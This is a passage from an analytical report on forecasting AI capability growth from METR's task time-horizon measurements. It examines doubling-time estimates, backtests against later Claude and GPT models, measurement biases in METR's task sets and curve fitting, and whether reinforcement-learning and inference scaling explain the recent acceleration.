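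Another possible break has since appeared on a different measure. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If time horizons also sped up then, even a fit that starts with models from 2024 would go back too far to estimate the current pace.

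That result also depends on which models are included in the fit. The commentator thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The slope itself looks steeper only when the company's unreleased models are included. METR's horizon series contains only public models, so a change that began inside the companies would appear in it late.

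### Testing the windows against later models

A backtest checks a doubling time against models that came out after the starting point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 followed 273 days later. With a doubling time of 207 days, the forecast for late November is

60 × 2^(273/207) ≈ 150 minutes

A doubling time of 122 days, or four months, gives a forecast horizon of 283 minutes, and one of 89 days gives 503 minutes. METR measured 320 minutes. The slow forecast was 1.1 doublings too low, the four-month forecast 0.2 too low, and the 89-day forecast 0.7 too high.

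A doubling time near four months fits best in this comparison, but only the slow forecast was made in advance. METR got 89 days by fitting a line through models that included Opus 4.5, and four months is a middle value that nobody had committed to beforehand. A fairer alternative to the slow forecast is the 143 days that Kwa and colleagues calculated from the 2024 models alone. It gives a horizon of 225 minutes, which is half a doubling too low. The long-window estimate from the same paper misses by twice as much.

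Two models are not enough to determine which doubling time is right, because the uncertainty in both horizons is too large. METR's interval is 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. Growth from 106 to 170 minutes in the 273 days between the models would mean a doubling time of 400 days, while growth from 32 to 729 minutes would mean 61 days. Both extremes are unlikely, because a task set that overstates one model's horizon tends to overstate the other's too, but a much narrower range would still contain all three doubling times.

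The choice of starting model matters as much. If the backtest starts with o3 instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the doubling time up to Opus 4.5 is 158 days. If it starts with GPT-5, the doubling time is 188 days, which is close to the long-run value, and a forecaster could present the same Opus 4.5 measurement as proof that the pace had not changed.

Moving the end point has the opposite effect. Starting again from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the three doubling times predict horizons of about 3.2, 7 and 15 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in early February 2026. METR estimated 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The prediction from the longest doubling time is below that interval, although it would rise to 5.6 hours, just inside it, if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon were at the top of its own range. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 was also too low.

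These tests all cover a period of rapid growth, which favours short windows. In a test that starts a year earlier, the longer window does better. In May 2024, a forecaster using only models since 2023 would have seen horizons grow from 3.5 minutes to 5 in fourteen months, a doubling time of more than two years. Extended to November 2025, that pace gives a horizon of 8 minutes. A line through all five models in the table up to May 2024, starting with GPT-2, gives 29 minutes. Both forecasts are far below the 320 minutes METR measured.

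A more informative backtest would repeat this exercise at every past release. The analyst would fit a trend to each competing window using only the models then available, predict the horizons of the next few leading models, and record the errors in doublings. The test forecasts should also reach as far ahead as the real one. A window that predicts the next model well may do badly over the five doublings between Opus 4.5 and a one-month horizon, because a temporary burst or lull has time to end. The series since 2019 contains only one lull and one burst of this size, so forecasters have very little evidence about how long the present pace will last.

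## Checking whether the measurement creates the acceleration

If METR's tasks, human times or fitted curves overstate recent horizons more than older ones, horizons will seem to double faster than they really do. An error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, so the flaws that matter here are those that grow with task length or release date.

### Errors in level and errors in slope

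Suppose that a task with a true length of t goes into METR's records as

c × t^γ

A model with a true horizon of h then gets a measured horizon of c × h^γ, and taking logarithms gives

log(measured horizon) = log c + γ × log h

The constant c moves the whole trend line up or down. The exponent γ multiplies its slope, so a γ of 1.1 makes horizons appear to double 10% more often than they do.

An error of this kind has a larger effect when the trend is fitted over a shorter period. Suppose METR overstates the length of long tasks by a factor of two relative to short ones, so that Claude Opus 4.5's measured horizon includes one doubling that never happened. Measured horizons doubled about 13 times between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, and removing one doubling lengthens the doubling time from 187 days to 202. They doubled only six times between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, so removing one lengthens the doubling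 time from 93 days to 112.

Errors can also be larger for newer models. If developers' training resembled METR's tasks more closely every year, and this inflated horizons by a further 20% a year, a measured doubling time of 88.6 days would correspond to a true one of about 95. In *how to game the metr plot*, shash42 (2025) points out that the horizons of 2025 depended on only 14 tasks of one to four hours. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on them, even inadvertently. A reply to the post defends the exponential trend with six years of earlier data and similar trends in other datasets. This evidence gives strong support to exponential growth but less to the faster doubling time, which depends mostly on models from 2024 and 2025.

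The definition of success can also change the doubling time. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, compares models with people's own success rate at each task length instead of a fixed 50%. The length at which the two success curves cross doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The slopes of the curves can explain a difference this large. People also fail more often on longer tasks, but their success rate falls more slowly than the models' does. If the slope is β for models and b for people, each doubling of the 50% horizon moves the crossing point by β/(β − b) doublings. A human slope about 0.7 times the models' slope would shorten the doubling time from 6.8 months to 1.9. The two doubling times can therefore describe the same progress, and a forecaster who uses the shorter one needs a target that is also defined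 by the crossing point.

By contrast, Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, describes a large error that does not change the slope. Tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, and Moss argues that hard tasks lower a model's horizon more than easy ones raise it. He concludes that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Because he finds the same shift for every model, it delays forecasts by at most about a year. A tenfold change is 3.3 doublings, so a one-year delay implies a doubling time of about three and a half months. At 196.5 days per doubling, the delay would be 21 months.

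### What changed when METR enlarged its task set

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its original 170, removed 15, and revised the description or human time estimate of another 53. It also moved its evaluations from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the horizons measured for older models went down and those for newer models went up.

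| Model | Horizon on TH1 | Horizon on TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

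The revision raised measured growth between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 from 5.7 doublings to 6.5. About four fifths of that increase comes from a lower estimate of GPT-4's horizon, and the rest from a higher estimate of Opus 4.5's.

METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and a relatively small share to the switch in software from Vivaria to Inspect. When it ran the old tasks on both systems, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes on Vivaria and 6.0 on Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes on Vivaria and 78 on Inspect. On the new tasks, the two systems gave nearly the same horizons. The software still affects comparisons that start from GPT-4o. On the old tasks, the doubling time between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 is 113 days with Vivaria and 102 with Inspect.

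The new estimate of 131 days is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval describes how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and TH1.1 kept 155 tasks from the old set, so the two estimates should agree more closely. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had no strict rule for choosing them, so TH1 and TH1.1 measure slightly different trends.

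For a forecast that starts from Opus 4.5 and uses models released since 2023, the revision moves the predicted date of a one-month task horizon from March 2028 to September 2027, even though no model had changed.

### The length of the long tasks

The enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. This narrowed the statistical uncertainty, and the upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks, one fewer than in the old set, and the other 26 have only estimated times.

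These estimates can be badly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task its author wrote in an easy and a hard version, which METR's data put at 18 hours and 10 hours respectively.

In a March 2026 note, METR estimated the size of such errors from tasks that had several human times, or both an estimated and a measured time. About 80% of individual human attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. Random errors of this size would mostly cancel out for tasks of medium length, but not for the longest ones. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times METR has overestimated, which makes the strongest models' horizons too long.

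METR tried two ways to measure the effect. Capping every task at eight hours reduced recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. METR also added artificial noise to the task lengths, recorded how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a dataset with no noise. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes but had little effect on models before Opus 4.5. The result is very uncertain, because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Still, an error that inflates only the newest models' horizons makes growth look faster than it was.

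The size of the speedup depends on the time window. With the lower horizon for Opus 4.6, the doubling time since the first GPT-4 lengthens from 138 days to 151 (9%). That fits ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis, in which every treatment of the human times changed doubling times by less than 10%. He also included the uncertainty from failed human attempts, tasks with few attempts, and tasks with only an estimated time in the final estimates, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

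His results also suggest why failed attempts have little effect on the slope. Even if accounting for them raised the oldest model's horizon by 28% and the newest model's by 47%, the lowest and highest increases in his range, growth between the two models would rise by only a fifth of a doubling.

The bias he could not test for would work in the opposite direction from METR's noise. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, they finished faster than typical contractors would have, so the recorded lengths of those tasks are too short. The best models' true horizons would then be longer than METR's estimates, and the true doubling time shorter. If correcting for this added one doubling between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the doubling time over that period would be 131 days instead of 151. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

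### The curve through passes and failures

METR's statistical method also added a smaller error. Until 3 March 2026, METR fitted each model's success curve with a penalty on β², the square of the curve's slope. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularisation, to stop a fit from following noise, but METR's penalty made all the curves too shallow.

A curve that is too shallow overestimates strong models' horizons and underestimates weak models' horizons. Most of METR's tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the curve mainly has to match a high success rate on those tasks. If it falls too slowly from there, it reaches 50% at too long a task length. Most tasks are longer than a weak model's horizon, so a shallow curve that matches the failures reaches 50% at too short a task length. The penalty therefore exaggerated growth. Removing it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to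 20% and changed earlier ones less.

The January figures predate this correction. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20%, to 256 minutes, the doubling time since GPT-4o would lengthen from 93 days to 99. The lower starting horizon and the slower pace would together delay the date when the horizon reaches one month by about two months.

Even without the penalty, occasional failures on easy tasks can distort the curve. The logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very short task, so a few such failures make the fitted curve much shallower. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Similarly, improvement on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon (METR, 2026).

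METR also tried other curves, including ones that allow more failures on easy tasks and ones with no fixed shape. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The higher 80% estimates conflict with Moss's claim that METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long, so forecast dates that require 80% success could be too early or too late.

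METR also recalculated the horizons using only tasks whose descriptions and solutions are not public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing the RE-Bench research engineering problems, all of which are public. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run on two of these problems, while Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on one and had succeeded in a quarter of its runs on the other. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine. In its view, Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation problems, and a few tasks can have a large influence on a horizon.

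The next table shows how these treatments of Opus 4.6 would affect a forecast. Each forecast uses the constant doubling time that links an earlier model to Opus 4.6 and extends that pace until the horizon reaches one work month. The horizons of earlier models stay at METR's January values because the corrections change them much less.

| Treatment of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Doubling time since GPT-4 (March 2023) | One-month date | Doubling time since GPT-4o (May 2024) | One-month date |
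|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate | 11 h 59 min | 138 days | July 2027 | 88 days | January 2027 |
| No failures under 15 minutes | about 9 h | 146 days | October 2027 | 94 days | March 2027 |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 151 days | December 2027 | 97 days | April 2027 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 153 days | December 2027 | 98 days | April 2027 |
| Private tasks, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 163 days | April 2028 | 106 days | July 2027 |

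The harshest treatment delays the crossing date by six months in one case and nine in the other, because it both lowers the starting horizon and lengthens the doubling time. None of the treatments lengthens the doubling time back to seven months. For horizons to have doubled every 196.5 days since the first GPT-4, Opus 4.6's true horizon would have to be about two and a half hours, less than half the lower bound of METR's confidence interval.

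### The easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

When fitting its curves, METR also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the results of 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models completed it, and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve is close to a straight line, apart from the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

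They tested their curves on groups of related tasks that they had left out of the fit. The new estimates did better than a straight-line version on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy. The gain came mostly from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the new horizon was outside METR's confidence interval. The different methods gave nearly identical curves for the strongest models, so the flat stretch hardly affects the starting horizon of a forecast made today.

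It could still affect the slope, because the best models crossed this easy range just when growth seems to have sped up. Nguyen and Fithian draw no conclusion about doubling times. The possible effect on the slope is an inference from one of their results, and another of their results is evidence against it.

Besides horizons, their method gives each model an ability score that does not need converting into human time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly match the logarithms of METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996. For horizons as spread out as those from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, that means the two typically differ by only about a quarter of a doubling. METR fits each straight-line model to tasks of every length, so a flat stretch in one part of the range has little influence on the result. The sudden gain in METR's series was about two doublings, so the ability scores must rise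 sharply at that point too, and the flat stretch probably explains little of the gain.

The ability scores also depend on a modelling choice, which is to treat equal increases in the log-odds of success as equal progress. A second check is to leave out the 2-to-30-minute range and compare growth below and above it. From GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, horizons rose from 2 to 30 seconds, doubling about every 290 days. Among the four leading models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, all with horizons of an hour or more, they doubled every 120 days. Adding Opus 4.6 makes the doubling time 109 days with METR's estimate and 128 days with the noise-adjusted one.

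GPT-3.5's horizon is poorly measured, but doubling it to one minute would only shorten the earlier doubling time to about 230 days, so growth was roughly twice as fast above the flat stretch as below it.

### Why horizons above 16 hours were unreliable

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to estimate the model's horizon. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence for an upper bound on its horizon. He concluded in April 2026 that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be real or a statistical artefact.

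Horizon estimates quickly lose precision as the horizon grows. Suppose that all 31 long tasks take people 12 hours and that a model's success curve has a slope of 1. The model should complete about 18 of them with a horizon of 16 hours, 23 with a horizon of 32 hours, and 26 with a horizon of 64 hours. Chance can easily change the count by two or three tasks, so a few lucky successes could look like a doubling of the horizon.

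Running each task many times does not help much. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated runs on a task all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Eight runs on one task therefore provide much less information than one run on each of eight different tasks.

METR treats horizon estimates above 16 hours on TH1.1 as unreliable and leaves models with such estimates out of its trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on how coding agents affect the economics of software, follows the same rule when it projects METR's horizons. The paper calculates its ranges by resampling the models, while METR calculates its intervals by resampling the tasks.

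The 16-hour rule removes the noisiest estimates but introduces a small bias. A model with a true horizon of 15 hours stays in the fit if noise lowers its estimate but drops out if noise pushes the estimate above 16 hours. The remaining models near the limit will therefore have estimates that are too low on average, which will make the fitted doubling time somewhat too long.

### METR's longer tasks

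The longer tasks in TH2 provide a further test. If the shortage of long tasks had created the faster growth, adding longer tasks should have brought the doubling time back towards seven months. Kinniment and colleagues instead estimated a doubling time of about 110 days with TH2. This is between the TH1.1 estimates for models since 2023 and for models since 2024, and close to the 109 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 on the older tasks.

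Human times are still in doubt in TH2, since METR estimated how long the added tasks would take people. TH2's mix of tasks may also change the slope, as a different mix did in January 2026. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time beyond 30 hours. Horizons could jump with little improvement in the models if difficulty levels off again, or stall while the models keep improving if it steepens.

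Results were weaker on the tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

These ratings show improvement but don't give a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. The 3.6-month doubling time is therefore best supported for tasks with a clear test of success. It may be too short for research that depends on judgement. Naam argues that horizons on OpenAI's internal research tasks have grown more slowly than METR's trend predicts.

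## Deciding whether trained reasoning was a one-time jump

Even if task horizons have grown faster since 2024, their growth may soon slow. Reasoning models appeared during that period, and a company can introduce reasoning training only once. A forecaster has to judge whether the gains from that training have ended, will end later, or will continue.

### Three hypotheses as equations

Let y be the base-2 logarithm of the best model's horizon and t the date in years. Horizons follow the old trend, y = a + b × t, until a break at date c, doubling b times a year. The hypotheses differ only in what happens after the break.

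Under a one-time jump, horizons rise by J doublings at the break and then grow at the old rate:

y = a + b × t + J

Under a temporary acceleration, horizons gain d extra doublings a year until an end date e, and then keep what they have gained:

y = a + b × t + d × (t − c) until e

y = a + b × t + d × (e − c) after e

Under a lasting change of rate, the extra growth has no end date:

y = a + b × t + d × (t − c)

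If trained reasoning caused a one-time jump, new models lie on a line parallel to the old trend, so a fit to those models alone should give the old doubling time. If it caused a lasting speedup, the same fit gives a shorter doubling time, and the lead over the old trend widens every year. Horizons measured during a speedup can't be used to tell whether it will last.

A temporary acceleration also leaves a permanent gain. Suppose horizons used to double every seven months, doubled every 3.5 months for the three years from January 2024, and then returned to doubling every seven months. They would stay 5.1 doublings, or about 35-fold, above the old trend. That gain would take three years at the slower rate, so horizons would reach every later threshold three years earlier than the old trend implied.

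The next table starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 320 minutes. The slower doubling time is seven months, rounded up from the 196.5 days that METR estimated for the full series. This rounding moves the date when the horizon reaches one month from July to October 2028. The faster doubling time is 3.5 months, which lies between METR's estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024.

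| Hypothesis | Horizon at end of 2026 | Horizon at end of 2027 | One work month | One work year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump, already finished | 20 hours | 65 hours | October 2028 | November 2030 |
| Fast rate ends with 2026 | 73 hours | 240 hours | September 2027 | October 2029 |
| Fast rate lasts | 73 hours | 780 hours | May 2027 | May 2028 |

These dates depend on how long fast growth continues after November 2025. The size of the jump does not affect them, because Opus 4.5's horizon already includes it. The fast rate is twice the slow one, so each month of fast growth produces as many doublings as two slow months and brings the crossing date forward by one month. If fast growth ended in June 2026 instead of December, the one-month date would be March 2028.

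### Why gains from reinforcement learning might run out

The main reason to expect a slowdown is the amount of compute, or number of arithmetic operations, that reinforcement learning requires. In early reasoning models, nearly all of the training compute went into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that adding reinforcement learning increased total training compute by only about 1%.

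Suppose that reinforcement learning takes r times as much compute as pre-training. Ten times as much of it then multiplies the total by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training compute | After a tenfold increase | Total training compute grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2 |

If reinforcement learning makes up 1% of a company's training costs, increasing it a hundredfold only doubles the total. After that, the total grows almost as fast as reinforcement learning does. In July 2025, a chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. By his estimate, companies had by then scaled up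 reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by a million, which no company can afford. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 before growth stopped being cheap.

Getting from compute to a doubling time takes two more steps. One is to establish how ability depends on compute. In OpenAI's published charts, scores on a mathematics competition rise by roughly the same number of points each time the compute used for reinforcement learning grows tenfold. Progress therefore depends on how many times a company can multiply its compute, and adding the same amount each year produces smaller and smaller gains.

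The other step is to estimate how fast that compute can grow. According to Ord, o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, which came out four months earlier, and GPT-5's results four months later are consistent with another tenfold increase. That pace is a thousandfold a year. If reinforcement learning now uses as much compute as pre-training, pre-training stays constant, and a company's total training compute grows fourfold a year, reinforcement learning can grow only sevenfold in the first year and 4.4-fold in the second. On a logarithmic scale, sevenfold is 28% of a thousandfold, so reinforcement learning would contribute about a quarter as much to progress as before in the first year, and about a fifth in the second.

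Forecasters who accepted this reasoning early in 2026 expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, often back to a doubling every seven months. But the argument predicts only that one source of growth will weaken, and the new pace depends on all the others. Ord believes that the growth of pre-training had already stalled before reasoning models arrived. If so, the source that drove much of the old trend is gone too, and horizons could end up doubling more slowly than every seven months. If horizons grew fast until the end of 2026 and then doubled every 12 months, they would reach one work month in March 2028 and one work year in October 2031.

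### How much each tenfold increase buys

Ord concludes that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently. His evidence starts with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. In one chart, a hundredfold increase in inference compute (the compute a trained model uses while answering) raised the score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. That slope is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this estimate fairly well, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

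Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this evidence is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and the slopes are based on only a few points. Better algorithms can also make the slope steeper. In one study of reinforcement learning, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as GRPO, a widely used algorithm, although the experiments were far smaller than the training of o1 or o3. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost, so it has probably found large savings since.

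Epoch AI's reply weakens Ord's conclusion but leaves the limit on compute in place. If the line is twice as steep, a sevenfold increase in compute would produce about 56% of the progress that a thousandfold increase used to produce, instead of 28%. Progress would still slow, but much less. To hold the old pace, companies would need to keep improving their algorithms at a similar rate every year.

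Ord's charts also cover mathematics, where scores run from 0 to 100%, and don't directly measure task horizons. Nobody outside the companies can yet calculate how many times the horizon doubles when reinforcement learning increases tenfold. METR's horizon estimate for GPT-5 is 1.8 times its estimate for o3, but OpenAI may have changed much besides reinforcement learning between the two models.

### Gains from thinking longer

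Reinforcement learning also teaches models to make good use of much longer chains of reasoning. A company pays for training once, but the longer chains cost money every time someone uses the model. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), tries to separate the two effects. He assumes that Anthropic built Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model, from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of three benchmarks, he plots the reasoning model's score against the length of its output and draws a line through the points. The vertical distance from the older model's score up to that line is the gain at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer output.

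| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest chains of reasoning were about 30 times as long as the older model's output. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier used the same data to estimate that only half the improvement came from longer reasoning. They compared the older model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning mode turned off, which still wrote about twice as much as the older model. Ord counts the benefit of that extra text as a gain from longer output, which explains part of the difference between the two estimates.

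If horizons also grew mainly through higher spending on each task, that growth would have a limit. Companies save no money by replacing a person with an AI system that costs as much, so spending can rise only until it reaches the cost of human labour. Ord's test is whether the cost of running the best agents grows faster than their horizons. If both triple every year, AI labour stays equally cheap compared with human labour, but if costs grow faster, it becomes less competitive.

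Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) that most recent progress does not use up this gap. He imagines a graph of the budget for a task against the longest task a worker can do for that money. For people the graph is a straight line, since a task twice as long costs twice as much in wages. He expects an AI model's line to be similar on shorter tasks and then level off, as further spending helps less and less. A better model's line levels off later, so the model can complete longer tasks at the same fraction of the human cost, and its total bill rises only because the tasks are bigger.

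Greenblatt drew his graph with invented data to illustrate the distinction, and only suspected that progress in 2025 was mostly of this kind. He names one likely exception, the AI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where some of the key advances probably involved spending much more relative to human cost. In a comment on the post, he warns against reading METR's cost data as the best a model can do on a given budget. The data show what an agent had achieved when it was cut off early, and an agent that knew its budget from the start might plan differently and do better.

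A further analysis from Redwood Research finds that current models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this fraction has not risen as horizons have grown. These measurements are much better evidence on the forecast question than Ord's three benchmarks, because they concern the horizon itself and compare costs with human wages.

At 3%, the cost ratio could double five times before AI labour became as expensive as human labour. If running costs began to double every three months while horizons doubled every 3.5 months, the ratio would double every 21 months, and the cost advantage of AI would last almost nine years. If costs grew at twice the rate of horizons, the advantage would last only about 18 months, but there is no sign of growth that fast in Redwood Research's measurements.

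The same 3% also limits how much companies could gain by spending more. Greenblatt suggests that on tasks whose results are easy to check, each doubling of the horizon beyond the levelling-off point might take eight times the budget. Raising spending from 3% to 100% of the human cost would then add 1.7 doublings, a true one-time jump equal to about a year of growth at the slow rate.

Costs also fall after a model comes out. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning opens up new tasks largely by making long outputs useful, and that the first model to do such a task may be expensive to run. But it estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability drops five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (words or parts of words) to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while in December 2025 GPT-5.2 needed about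 five million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the saving was about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. At the most optimistic rate, tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it could cost $500 two years later.

Epoch AI warns that part of this trend may be an artifact of measuring it with benchmarks, because small models that imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work. The crossing date is when a model first reaches the target horizon, whatever it costs. Falling prices affect how soon afterwards companies could use that model widely.

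### Progress without written reasoning

Researchers can estimate how much of the growth came from reasoning by stopping models from reasoning in text. A model computes each token in a single forward pass, one run through its network. If it has to answer immediately, it can't write out intermediate steps, so training in long chains of reasoning should help it much less.

Epoch AI notes that what models can work out in a single forward pass also appears to be growing exponentially, and that reinforcement learning does not seem to be the cause. This suggests that other sources of progress have not stalled, and that part of the growth in horizons would continue even if reinforcement learning stopped helping. However, the improvement may require larger models, which cost more to run per token.

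The doubling time of horizons without written reasoning would show how much of the growth comes from other sources. If those horizons doubled every seven months while ordinary ones doubled every 3.5 months, about half of the doublings would come from other sources. If they doubled every two years, the share would be only 15%, and a forecaster would have much more reason to fear a slowdown. Epoch AI's observation shows the direction of the trend but doesn't include a doubling time in human hours.

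### Whether the acceleration began with reasoning models

If trained reasoning caused the faster growth, the growth should have sped up around September 2024, when o1-preview came out. The best-fitting two-segment line through the nine leading models in the earlier table bends in May 2024, at GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. The Epoch Capabilities Index has its break in April 2024.

The horizon data cannot fix the date that precisely. The table has no models from the nine months between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Two joined lines leave a total squared error of 1.6 if the bend is in May 2024, 2.5 if it is in September 2024, and 2.7 if it is in November 2023, all far below the 10.9 left by a single straight line. The bend could therefore have come with o1-preview or almost a year before it.

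The date chosen for the bend also affects the forecast. With a bend in September 2024, the same rise fits into less time, so the doubling time after the bend falls from 93 days to 79. That would bring the one-month crossing date, projected from Opus 4.5, forward from March 2027 to December 2026. A forecaster who attributes the acceleration to reasoning models and extends it indefinitely therefore gets an even earlier date than one who leaves the cause open.

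The compute-share argument gives a reason to expect fast growth to end, but only if reinforcement learning caused that growth. If horizons were already growing faster by the spring of 2024, the argument would be weaker, because something else must have contributed. We could not predict when that other source will run out from the amount of compute reinforcement learning uses.

### What later models show

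The one-time jump can also be tested directly by fitting the nine models with a single slope and a step between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This fit gives a jump of 2.9 doublings, about sevenfold, and a doubling time of 248 days both before and after. Its total error is 2.1, only slightly worse than the 1.6 for two joined lines, which use the same number of parameters. The series up to November 2025 therefore barely favours a change of rate over a jump.

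A forecaster who believes in a jump should not use seven months as the slow doubling time, because a line fitted to the whole series counts the jump as ordinary growth and so overstates the underlying pace. With a doubling time of 248 days, starting from Opus 4.5, the horizon reaches one month in April 2029, half a year later than in the table of hypotheses. That date may be too late, because the 248-day estimate relies heavily on the slow months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, when growth may have been unusually low.

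A better test is whether models released after the jump returned to the old pace, as they should have if it happened only once. Horizons doubled every 120 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, compared with every 253 days up to GPT-4o. With so few models, a difference this large would appear about 14% of the time even if the underlying rate had never changed. Adding Claude Opus 4.6 lowers that probability to 2% with METR's 12-hour estimate of its horizon, or to 6% with the estimate adjusted for noise in the task lengths. These percentages assume errors are independent across models, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

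Opus 4.6 also provides the first test of predictions from the nine-model fits. For its release date, the jump predicts a horizon of 4.7 hours and the joined lines predict 12.7 hours. METR's estimate of 12 hours clearly supports the joined lines, but Cotra does not take that estimate literally, and the noise-adjusted estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes is almost exactly halfway between the two predictions on a logarithmic scale.

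In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues used METR's longer tasks to estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months for recent models, about half the seven months that a finished jump or a full slowdown would eventually produce. How strongly this counts against a slowdown depends on the fitting window, because including older models can hide a recent change. The next table gives the doubling time that a straight line fitted in November 2026 would give under each hypothesis, assuming leading models came out at regular intervals and METR measured them without error.

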